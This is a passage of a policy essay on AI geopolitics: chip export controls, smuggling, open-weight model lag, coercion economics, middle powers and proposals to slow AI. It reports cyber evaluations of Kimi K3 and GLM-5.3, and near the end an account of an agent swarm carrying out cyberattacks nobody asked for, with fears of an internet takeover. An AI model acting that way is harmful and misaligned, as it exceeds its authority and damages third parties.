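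Chinese companies have filled much of the shortfall with smuggled or rented American chips. In *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존*, the South Korean journalist 정 (2026) cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress that Chinese AI companies got about 24 per cent of their computing power from chips rented in foreign data centres and about 22 per cent from smuggled chips.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the total through 2025 as the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Its middle estimate was 660,000, roughly a third of China's computing power. One clue is that China's customs records show $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of exports. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records and trade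 data to trace other likely routes, including purchases by universities.

Renting chips was easier because the US government did little to stop it until November 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The companies probably preferred these data centres to American ones because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States.

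Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected China's computing power to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later. Rented chips would account for 2.8 million of that, up from 1 million. If China lost all of them and everything else went as forecast, it would have 6 million, about a third less than expected but still more than it has now.

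The rule's first effects suggest that a supplier can recover some leverage by closing a route like this. 정 reported that Nvidia had told its partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that a UAE company had cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. The Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) was having trouble finishing its next model. Moonshot, a competitor, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to more than a year if it lost foreign computing power. Enforcement is still limited, though. The United States plans to have 20 export control officers abroad by the end of 2026, up from eight the year before.

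### How models spread

A buyer can choose from many more suppliers of AI models than of advanced chips. The reciprocal of Akimitsu's concentration index, which gives the equivalent number of equally sized suppliers, is about nine for frontier models and one for the most advanced lithography machines.

Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Chatham House credits the Chinese company DeepSeek's success partly to better memory management and synthetic (computer-generated) training data. American developers can use the same methods on many more chips, so efficiency helps a country that needs a decent model more than one that wants to match the best models.

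The American lead in chips has produced a surprisingly small lead in models. According to Institute for Progress figures reported by ServerNews, the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training, but the best Chinese models trail by only about six and a half months. If the computing power used to train the best models grows fourfold each year, a 16-fold advantage should produce a two-year lead. Chinese developers must be making up most of the difference in other ways.

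Leverage from AI can wear away through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to reproduce them. The developer needs only an account with the stronger model, not its weights. CNAS (2026) quotes a White House memorandum from April accusing "foreign entities, principally based in China" of copying on an industrial scale, which China denies. Anthropic attributes China's progress to talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but the Institute for Progress also thinks distillation is a main reason the gap is so small.

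Distillation makes it harder for a supplier to keep foreign users dependent on its model while staying ahead of rivals. If many people abroad use the model, losing access would hurt them, but rivals can also copy its capabilities by training their own models on its outputs. A model that never leaves the company is much harder to copy, but nobody abroad depends on it.

After an open-weight release, a supplier's remaining leverage comes from the difference between that model and the best closed one, which researchers usually express in months. Britain's AI Security Institute, in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, looked for the earlier closed model that each open-weight model matched. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives similar estimates for several kinds of work:

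| Measure | Date | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Overall capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber tasks (UK AISI) | January–September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber tasks (UK AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber tasks (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |

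The figures show no clear trend, and some may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers cannot study in advance.

### What Kimi K3 could and could not do

A model's average lag behind the best models may not show that it lacks the one ability a government wants. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it planned to publish as an open-weight model later that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how the model did when British and American government testers examined its hacking skills. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then. But it never achieved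 the most serious result, running an attacker's own code on the target, which the best closed models did on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

The testers also asked Kimi K3 to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times.

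The simulated network in this comparison had no defenders, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is also based on a single benchmark. Even so, a government that could not get the best closed models in July would have found Kimi K3 a poor substitute when writing complete attacks or checking whether others could write them.

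That may not have lasted long. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes had been published but had not yet reached users. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but they suggest that refusing access to a cyber model may give a supplier leverage for months rather than years.

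### What renews a lead

A lag that stays the same in months can matter more when progress speeds up. Suppose the length of the longest task that the best models can complete doubles every six months, and open-weight models trail by six months. The open-weight models can then complete tasks half as long. If the length starts doubling every three months, the same lag means they can complete tasks only a quarter as long.

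AI that speeds up AI research could produce this kind of acceleration. A developer would use its best model to design the next one, and the country with more chips could run more automated researchers. Rhodium Group thinks the central question is whether AI that builds its successor without human help would give the leader a decisive advantage or take effect gradually. Followers can use the method too. The Chinese company MiniMax has said its M2.7 model helped with its own training, and CNAS worries that copying American models will let Chinese developers start their own acceleration sooner.

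A growing lead helps in bargaining only if the customer needs the extra capability. A tax office that is happy with last year's model has little reason to make concessions for this year's, whereas a cyber defence agency may need a model as capable as the ones its attackers use.

Suppliers also benefit when customers find it hard to switch. Programmers have spent years writing AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and much of it needs changes before it will run well on Huawei's chips. With AI models, the difficulty lies more in getting security approvals and moving the records that an AI agent has built up about an organisation. These obstacles can delay a switch but probably won't prevent it if the customer's government fears being cut off. AI that writes software may also make switching easier.

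American chips can keep customers loyal to American hardware, but not necessarily to American models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, pointed out that the data centres behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread. A country that runs Chinese models on American chips would still suffer from losing the chips, but Washington could not take its models away.

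### How threats drive customers away

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) explains why a dominant state can lose power by using it. It starts from a finding in the same economists' earlier paper, *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, that such a state gains power by coordinating threats across many relationships. A foreign company might refuse a demand if it risked losing one American supplier, but not if it risked losing its bank, cloud service and chips all at once.

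The basic version of their new model concerns payment services. There is one dominant state, the "hegemon", and many identical smaller countries. Banks in each country combine the hegemon's service, in quantity x<sub>j</sub>, with a home alternative, in quantity x<sub>h</sub>:

output = (A<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub><sup>σ</sup> + A<sub>h</sub>x<sub>h</sub><sup>σ</sup>)<sup>β/σ</sup>

Here σ sets how easily one service replaces the other, and β sets how quickly returns diminish. The productivity of the hegemon's service, A<sub>j</sub>, rises as more banks around the world use it. The productivity of the home service, A<sub>h</sub>, rises only with use at home. Events then unfold in three steps:

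1. Each government taxes or subsidises its own banks' use of the two services, and cannot change this later.
2. The hegemon tells each foreign bank to pay a sum T and use the mix of services it wants, or lose access.
3. The banks accept or refuse, and production takes place.

A bank earns V if it keeps both services and V° if it has only the home one. It accepts a charge of T when V − T is at least V°, so the hegemon charges the maximum, V − V°. This leaves the bank with V°, the same as if it had refused.

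Suppose, using made-up numbers, that banks earn 100 with both services and 60 with the home service alone. The hegemon takes 40, and the country keeps 60. But the home service is poor partly because few banks use it. If the government bans the hegemon's service and every bank switches, the home service improves and banks earn 75. The country gains 15, the hegemon loses its 40, and the world is 25 worse off. In the basic model every country does this, so the hegemon ends up with no power. Each departure also makes the hegemon's service less useful to those who remain, which Clayton and colleagues call a "fragmentation doom loop".

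The hegemon can do better by promising in advance to take only a small share. If it limits itself to 10 per cent of what the banks earn, it gets 10 and the country keeps 90, which is more than the 75 the country would get from a ban. The promise has to be binding, because once the banks rely on its service, the hegemon will be tempted to take 40. Clayton and colleagues see international institutions as one way for a dominant state to bind itself.

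Control also becomes much more valuable as it approaches a monopoly. In a standard formula for production functions of this type, with an elasticity of substitution of 3, losing a supplier that accounts for a share s of spending multiplies costs by 1/√(1 − s). Losing a supplier with 95 per cent of spending therefore multiplies costs by about 4.5, while losing one with 85 per cent multiplies them by only 2.6. A country that starts at 95 per cent can remove more than half of the threatened increase by moving a tenth of its total spending elsewhere.

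Governments are unlikely to abandon American AI altogether. Clayton and colleagues treat complete fragmentation as an extreme result, and their general model predicts only a tendency in that direction. They also assume a single hegemon, while a country leaving American AI may end up relying on China's. In their model, the hegemon loses nothing by punishing one tiny bank, whereas cutting off a whole country would cost American companies a major customer. Still, the model describes a real danger for the United States, especially after the June 2026 cutoff, because allies that expect it to use all its power over them have good reason to depend less on American AI.

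### What sovereign AI can protect

Many governments are investing in "sovereign AI", meaning systems that they or domestic companies control. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most countries can control where models run, what data they use and who governs them, but cannot keep training models at the pace of the leaders. The cost of a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a country that could just afford one today would need 8 to 43 times as much money in three years.

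Sovereign programmes also tend to shift dependence from models to chips. Switzerland's public universities released their own open model, Apertus, in 2025, but trained it on Nvidia chips. The European Union plans to help pay for several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and most of those chips will probably be American. Such projects weaken a threat to withdraw models, but a threat to stop selling chips is still serious.

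For a state that can't train its own frontier model, the cheapest protection is an open-weight model on local hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski think this protection is better than most people assume, but also more vulnerable to political decisions. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, and Beijing may decide to stop their free release. It has the legal tools. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. After a ban, a country that had planned its defences around regular free updates from China would have replaced its dependence on one foreign supplier with dependence on another.

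### GPS and encryption

The United States has lost technological leverage before, slowly with satellite navigation and faster with encryption. It built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its armed forces and let civilians use a less accurate signal for free. Until May 2000 it deliberately degraded that signal, so positions could be off by up to about 100 metres. European governments did not want their airports and armies to depend on a foreign military, and in 1999 the European Commission proposed a separate system, Galileo. The Pentagon objected, but EU ministers approved the project in 2002. China had started its own system, BeiDou, in 1994. A retired Chinese colonel later blamed a loss of GPS for two missiles that went astray near Taiwan in 1996, though nobody has confirmed this.

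Washington stopped degrading the GPS signal in 2000, and in 2007 it said its next generation of satellites would be unable to do so. This resembled the self-restraint that helps the hegemon in Clayton's model, but it did not persuade Europe or China to give up their projects. Europe's Galileo began offering services in 2016, 17 years after the Commission proposed it, and China's BeiDou became global in 2020, after 26 years. GPS kept its users because phones can receive several systems at once. But the United States can no longer deprive China's armed forces of satellite navigation by denying them GPS.

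American leverage over encryption disappeared much faster. In the early 1990s US law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies could usually export software only with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one such key in eight days with about 120 workstations. Foreign programmers could read the same published mathematics as Americans, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

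The Clinton administration tried to trade away its encryption export controls while they still had bargaining value. From late 1996 it let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover the keys. Customers did not want products whose keys the US government could recover, and in January 2000 the administration dropped most of the restrictions.

Chips are more like satellites, because building a replacement takes many years and a great deal of money. Published models spread like encryption software, but that precedent is a poor guide to how quickly other countries can make new models. A good programmer with a textbook could write an encryption program, while a new frontier model needs an enormous amount of computing power.

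### Sell, withhold or trade?

The United States could sell AI chips to keep others dependent, withhold them to preserve its lead, or trade the controls away before they lose value. Rhodium Group compared two of these policies in December 2026. In the first scenario, Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through the largest US cloud companies. In the second, Washington cracks down on foreign rentals and smuggling and withdraws the licences for Nvidia's H200 chip. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms could use:

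| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production stays weak | 2030, if it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals and supervised rental | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

China's own chip production could matter as much as American policy by 2030. Strict enforcement with strong Chinese production leads to the same fivefold gap as selling chips to China with weak Chinese production. If controls caused China's chip industry to succeed when sales would have kept it weak, the United States would gain nothing by 2030 from the stricter policy. But Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei make strong production look unlikely, and a larger gap before 2030 could still matter. Rhodium Group thinks either policy requires closing the smuggling and unregulated rental routes first, because Washington can neither sell nor withhold what Chinese companies can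 already get without its permission.

Supporters of selling American chips to China can point out that Chinese companies still want them, despite Beijing's talk of self-reliance. The Institute for Progress expected American designs to provide about 65 per cent of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. The supporters' case would be much stronger if Chinese companies bought fewer Huawei chips whenever Nvidia's were available and Beijing then made a concession to keep the supply coming. Beijing has instead discouraged purchases, so the United States has not yet gained much leverage from China's dependence.

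CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the reasoning behind withholding, which is that export controls hold China back while American investment pushes ahead, in the hope that the United States will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. A lasting lead in AGI could be worth more than any concession China might offer. The next year should test this strategy fairly well. If the November rule takes away much of China's rented computing power and Chinese models fall a year or more behind, withholding works. If they stay about six months behind, chips matter less than supporters of the controls think.

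The case for trading now depends on how fast the controls are losing value. Suppose China would make a concession worth 100 to Washington today but only 50 next year, and another year of controls is worth 30. Waiting brings 30 + 50 = 80, which is less than 100, so Washington should trade now. If the concession would still be worth 80 next year, waiting brings 110 and is the better choice. The case for an early trade would be stronger if Huawei could make large numbers of a chip close to Nvidia's, or if China made a specific offer that inspectors could verify. Such a chip looks several years away, so Washington has little reason to rush into a deal on chips. It has less time to make a deal on models, because an open-weight replacement may appear before negotiators have agreed on an agenda.

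## What leverage do states without frontier AI have?

States without a frontier AI developer still control several things that developers could not quickly replace. Threats to withhold them have achieved little, because the other side can usually do more damage in return. Most of these states have done better by offering them instead. Acting jointly could make retaliation less dangerous, but governments have barely tried it for AI.

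### What AI developers need from abroad

Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but according to War on the Rocks, it depends on Japanese chemicals, mostly American design software, and Dutch lithography machines, which in turn need German lasers and optics. Besides chips, AI developers need money, electricity, sites and paying customers.

| Asset | How replaceable is it? | Cost to the holder of withholding it | Use in negotiations |
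|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | No other source for the most advanced; years to copy | Lost sales, and perhaps American parts and goodwill | Mostly under American pressure |
| Taiwanese chipmaking | Very hard, though TSMC is building factories in Arizona | Its biggest customers and possibly American protection | Threatened South Africa in 2025; offered the United States investment |
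| South Korean memory chips | Hard; one American company, Micron, could supply part | A large share of national exports | No well-known threat |
| Japanese chip materials | Hard at first; easier after a few years | Customers who may not return | Restricted sales to South Korea in 2019 |
| Gulf money and energy | Other sources exist, but few are as large or as quick | Investment returns and access to chips | Offered in exchange for American chips |
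| Data centre sites | Easy before construction, hard afterwards | Future investment | Mostly offered to attract investors |
| Large markets | Hard for companies that need the revenue | Worse products for users; American tariffs | Used often, with frequent retreats |

Sites for data centres may be gaining value. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey in which American opposition to local data centres rose by 12 percentage points in four months. Europe is poorly placed to benefit because its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's.

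The longest test of any of these assets was a dispute between two American allies, Japan and South Korea. In July 2019, while the two governments were arguing over South Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export licensing for three chipmaking materials that South Korean companies bought mainly from Japanese firms. Japan cited security reasons for the controls. South Korean companies used up stocks, found other suppliers and began making some of the materials themselves. Japan agreed to lift the restrictions in March 2023, after a new South Korean president proposed to compensate the victims from a Korean fund. This was close to what Japan had wanted, but it took almost four years and a change of government in Seoul.

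Taiwan moved faster against a weaker opponent, South Africa, which wanted to move Taiwan's representative office out of the capital. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, then suspended them two days later when South Africa asked for talks. Taiwan has instead made offers to the United States, which supplies its weapons. In January 2026 it agreed that Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, which lowered tariffs on Taiwanese goods.

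States that offer their capabilities in a deal can lose the leverage those capabilities give them. Anton Leicht, in *Forging a Pax Silica*, points out that the United States wants to build at home the same capabilities it seeks from its allies. An ally may therefore expect a deal to last only until the American factories open. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, generally favours alliances built on mutual dependence because he thinks they would survive changes of government better than those built on shared values. But he notes reports from December 2025 that Washington had stopped carrying out a technology agreement with Britain to win concessions on unrelated trade matters.

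### Why the Netherlands followed Washington

The Dutch company ASML should be the best chokepoint any dependent state has. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) wrote that its machines give Europe "great leverage". *Challenges to Chokepoints* tested this idea through interviews with former senior American and Dutch officials about their negotiations between 2022 and 2024. Dylan, who wrote the paper and signs with a first name only, used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute.

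ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the smallest circuits, and it has never shipped one to China. The negotiations concerned its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, for which Nikon of Japan is the only competitor.

The United States restricted its own companies' equipment sales to China in October 2022, then asked its allies to do the same. President Biden raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in January 2023, and Jake Sullivan reached an unpublished deal later that month. In June the Dutch government announced that ASML would need licences to export its most precise DUV machines. It then granted licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

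That October, the United States extended its own export rules to somewhat less precise ASML machines. American export law usually covers a foreign product only if American parts make up more than a set share of its value, but the United States set that share at zero for these machines. The Dutch government revoked some of ASML's licences in January 2024. In September it adopted rules that matched the American ones, and these returned the licensing decisions to the Netherlands.

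The Dutch may have bargained less successfully than it appears. They got months of extra sales, and an American official publicly called the October 2022 controls on American companies a "down payment" for allied support. But Dylan's interviewees said that the January deal had already fixed the timetable, and that Washington objected to the extra shipments as soon as it learned of them. One former American official said that the Netherlands acted "because the United States was forcing them to".

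Washington could have gone further from the start, because its foreign direct product rule covers foreign goods made with American technology or software. Former officials said they held back mainly because Biden wanted to cooperate with allies, and partly because foreign companies might redesign their products without American parts. None mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation, which is striking even though officials may not like to admit that they feared an ally and the interviews cover only one administration.

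ASML's EUV machines give the Netherlands limited leverage, largely because they depend on American parts and technology. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the EUV light source in San Diego, and ASML builds the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Some of ASML's measuring tools come from San Jose. Washington could respond to a Dutch halt in deliveries by blocking the supply of parts to ASML.

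The Netherlands also relies on the United States for military protection, cloud services and access to finance. *The Limits of Leverage*, an essay by guywj on European chokepoints, argues that these dependencies outweigh whatever advantage the Dutch have in lithography. Cutting off a customer would also damage ASML, the source of Dutch leverage, because the company sells only a few dozen EUV machines a year to a handful of customers and improves the machines by working closely with them.

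Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a state leverage only if the other side cannot easily replace the asset, losing it would hurt the other side more than the holder, and the holder can survive escalation. Suppose the Netherlands halted deliveries, causing 100 units of harm to the United States and 40 to itself. If Washington then withheld parts and other cooperation, causing a further 10 units of harm to itself and 80 to the Netherlands, the totals would be 110 for the United States and 120 for the Netherlands. The Dutch would then have more reason to give way first, even though the halt alone hurt the United States more.

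The Dutch have also come under pressure from China. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch suspended the order in November.

Congress is now considering a tougher approach to ASML. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China, after which the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to the equipment of those that had not (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Dutch ministers went to Washington twice within a short period to discuss the bill (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export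 restrictions*). On 26 November the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Supporters of the bill hope to attach it to the annual defence bill in December.

As a threat, the bill gives the Dutch government little reason to comply beyond control over its own licensing, because ASML would lose much the same sales either way. ASML could also bear the loss better than in 2023. China accounted for nearly a third of its revenue in 2025 and should account for about 20 per cent in 2026. Demand for AI chips has also brought record quarterly sales that year. So far the Dutch have lobbied, protested publicly and worked with Brussels. Nobody has reported a Dutch threat to hold back machines.

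### Keeping both powers as suppliers

A state can also try to do business with both the United States and China. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states" and describes three ways they gain influence. They can delay commitments until they see whose technology and rules will prevail, side with one power on only some issues, and certify or audit AI systems for rivals that do not trust each other.

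Nash's formula shows why a second supplier helps. Suppose an American deal with the UAE is worth 100 and the United States' fallback is 20. If the UAE could get 40 from Chinese suppliers instead, the surplus is 40, and the UAE gets its fallback plus half the surplus, or 60. If its fallback without Chinese suppliers is only 10, it gets 45. The Chinese alternative is therefore worth 15 to the UAE in that negotiation. But if the deal requires the UAE to drop its Chinese suppliers, it will have the weaker fallback in the next negotiation.

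That is roughly what happened to G42, whose links with Huawei had given Washington a reason to make it an offer. Woodward and Rogoyski list limits on cooperation with China among the conditions the UAE has accepted. The UAE gained a great deal, but it could trade that concession only once, and the concession did not spare Emiratis from the cut-off of June 2026.

The UAE has kept a smaller hedge in software in case it loses access to American models. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on an open-weight model from China's Alibaba.

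Keeping both suppliers also has drawbacks. The UAE's F-35 purchase stalled partly over Huawei, and the American rule of November 2026 now restricts chip shipments to Singapore and Malaysia.

*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, recommends that middle powers (the stronger economies outside the United States and China) insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and be willing to turn to China if Washington refuses. But China could supply good models but very few advanced chips, and Japan or Taiwan could hardly threaten to seek protection from Beijing. The threat would be more credible from a Gulf state or Indonesia.

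### Could they bargain together?

Washington prefers to deal one at a time with countries that control chokepoints. In *Pax Silica*, which predates the EU's decision to join the American-led group of that name, the Elcano Royal Institute observed that the United States was prioritizing individual countries, starting with the Netherlands. The institute thought Europe's lack of a common chip policy reduced its bargaining power. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes a coalition whose members would pool their chokepoints to win access to frontier AI.

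Pooling leverage helps states more by protecting them from retaliation than by adding pressure. If TSMC cannot work without ASML's machines, stopping both does little more harm than stopping one, although a coalition can also close off substitutes such as Nikon's machines. In the Dutch example, the United States could do 80 of extra damage to one country while losing 10 itself. Doing the same to five countries would add 50 to its own losses, bringing them to 150, more than any single member would suffer.

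The weakness of such a coalition is that each member would do even better by making a separate deal. Leicht makes this objection in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), which criticises a plan by two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, for middle powers to threaten the United States in order to stop dangerous AI development. Leicht calls the plan an "all-in strategy with no off-ramps" that would richly reward any member for defecting. He accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but thinks using it would be "economically suicidal".

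Leicht's scepticism is mostly about using such leverage to control how American companies build AI. In *A roadmap for AI middle powers* he had recommended bottlenecks as a source of influence and growth, and Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Reed reports that Leicht has since gone further and proposed that allied democracies build frontier models together, for about $500 billion over four years. This would directly improve their fallback without threatening anyone. But they would still have to agree on who pays and where the computers go, and they would have to buy most of the chips from American companies.

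Woodward and Rogoyski favour cheaper steps, including negotiated guarantees of access and shared regional capability. A joint guarantee could require the supplier to give several months' notice before cutting off access, and allow all members to suspend purchases if the supplier broke the agreement with any one of them. Such a clause would worry American developers because they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. But the US government overrode their commercial interests in June 2026, and buyers have little power while chips are scarce.

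### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The European Union has a legal tool for collective retaliation, the Anti-Coercion Instrument. It adopted the instrument in 2023, after China blocked trade with Lithuania for letting Taiwan open a representative office under its own name. The European Commission first investigates, normally for up to four months. Member governments then decide whether another state is using trade or investment to force a change in policy. This decision requires a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. If talks fail, the EU can impose tariffs, restrict services and investment, shut companies out of public contracts or suspend some intellectual property rights. It could therefore target American cloud and AI companies, for which Europe is an important market, as well as American goods.

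The EU came closest to using its Anti-Coercion Instrument in January 2026, when Trump threatened several European countries with tariffs over Greenland. Emmanuel Macron called for its use, and Trump withdrew the threat within days, though falling markets and opposition in Congress may have mattered as much as Macron's call. *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust* (Scott, 2026) describes the dispute as a turning point for European officials, including those who deal with technology.

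The instrument is poorly suited to AI cut-offs. The order of June 2026 came with no known demand, so it probably did not count as coercion under the law, and it ended long before an investigation could have finished. The instrument is better suited to the MATCH Act, which would openly press the Netherlands to change its export policy. But EU countries that sell little chip equipment might not want a trade war over ASML.

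### Rules and taxes as leverage

The EU's other large asset is access to a market of about 450 million people. This affects how developers build AI only if complying in Europe changes the product everywhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives arguments against and for this happening. Privacy law made companies rebuild their data systems, and few wanted to run two versions, but an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and simply write more documents for European customers. However, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, which would be expensive to customise for each market.

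Other countries have given the EU little legal support. Schwab and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 jurisdictions they studied had provisions in at least three of four areas, such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. A developer that dislikes the EU's rules will therefore find weaker ones in many other jurisdictions.

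Taxes raise similar problems. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a "token tax", a percentage charge on what users pay for a model's work. The country where people use the model would collect it, so even a state with no data centres would get revenue. They acknowledge the objection that AI superpowers could veto such a tax. Canada's digital services tax is a precedent. Canada dropped it in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, because Trump had broken off trade talks over it. Twenty countries adopting the same tax on the same day would be harder to punish, but one country would have to announce it first.

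### "Not up for negotiation"

Washington has explicitly threatened to withhold AI hardware over other countries' digital laws. In August 2025 Trump warned countries with digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory that he would impose tariffs and restrict exports of American technology and chips. Eleven days later, the EU fined Google €2.95 billion. It had seemed less firm in July, when a leaked memo from the trade talks suggested that it might enforce its technology laws more gently in return for lower tariffs (Supramundane Agency, *Digital sovereignty can't be bargained away*, 2025).

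A year later the two sides were planning a regular technology dialogue. Axios reported that an EU delegation in the United States was working out how often the talks would be held and at what level. They were expected to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity, but the Commission's spokesman ruled out negotiating over European legislation.

Reports since then describe disputes more than agreements. In mid-July, Heiber complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Europe was moving to shut American companies out of sensitive cloud work (*Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion*, 2026). In November, the United States wanted to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact, but European governments objected to vague definitions and the risk to their freedom to regulate (Euronews, *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026). At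 the end of the month, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, rejected the case for the MATCH Act, insisting that Europe's own export controls worked (Euronews, *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy*, 2026).

Scott sees the two sides slowly moving closer on the substance of AI governance, despite the rhetoric. The EU could also make concessions without changing its laws. Leicht notes that it has repeatedly delayed enforcement of its AI Act, and he expects developers to enlist the American government whenever a requirement becomes a real burden. A later deadline or a smaller fine would be worth a lot to an American company, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the EU had granted it under pressure.

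## Can a lead in AI be traded for limits on AI?

The United States and China have begun formal talks about the dangers of AI, but neither has publicly accepted a limit on how powerful its models may become. A country that leads in AI might win such limits from a rival by offering to slow down, share the benefits or let inspectors in. But a country about to become much stronger has trouble making its promises believable, and nobody has yet shown that inspectors could check compliance with AI limits well enough to make up for the lack of trust.

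### Proposals to slow down together

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, began 2026 mainly wanting democracies to keep their lead in AI and later argued for using some of that lead to gain time. In May, Anthropic argued that democracies needed to lead because leading countries could shape the rules and norms for AI. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, and the coalition would try to make staying outside a growing disadvantage. Amodei thought a country three years behind in AI might be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

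By September he wanted AI companies to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up AI research since roughly the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that a swarm with similar faults but greater abilities could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. His plan has three steps:

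1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

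China matters even before the third step. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei's condition that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over China. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. But the best Chinese models are only about half a year behind, so American companies could gain no more time than that on their own. To get more, the United States would need either a longer lead or Chinese cooperation.

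Amodei (2026) wants to keep the American lead and also limit AI. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, but proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely. Under this plan, China would accept limits without getting the chips it wants. It would gain some protection from accidents in American laboratories, but might have to accept staying behind.

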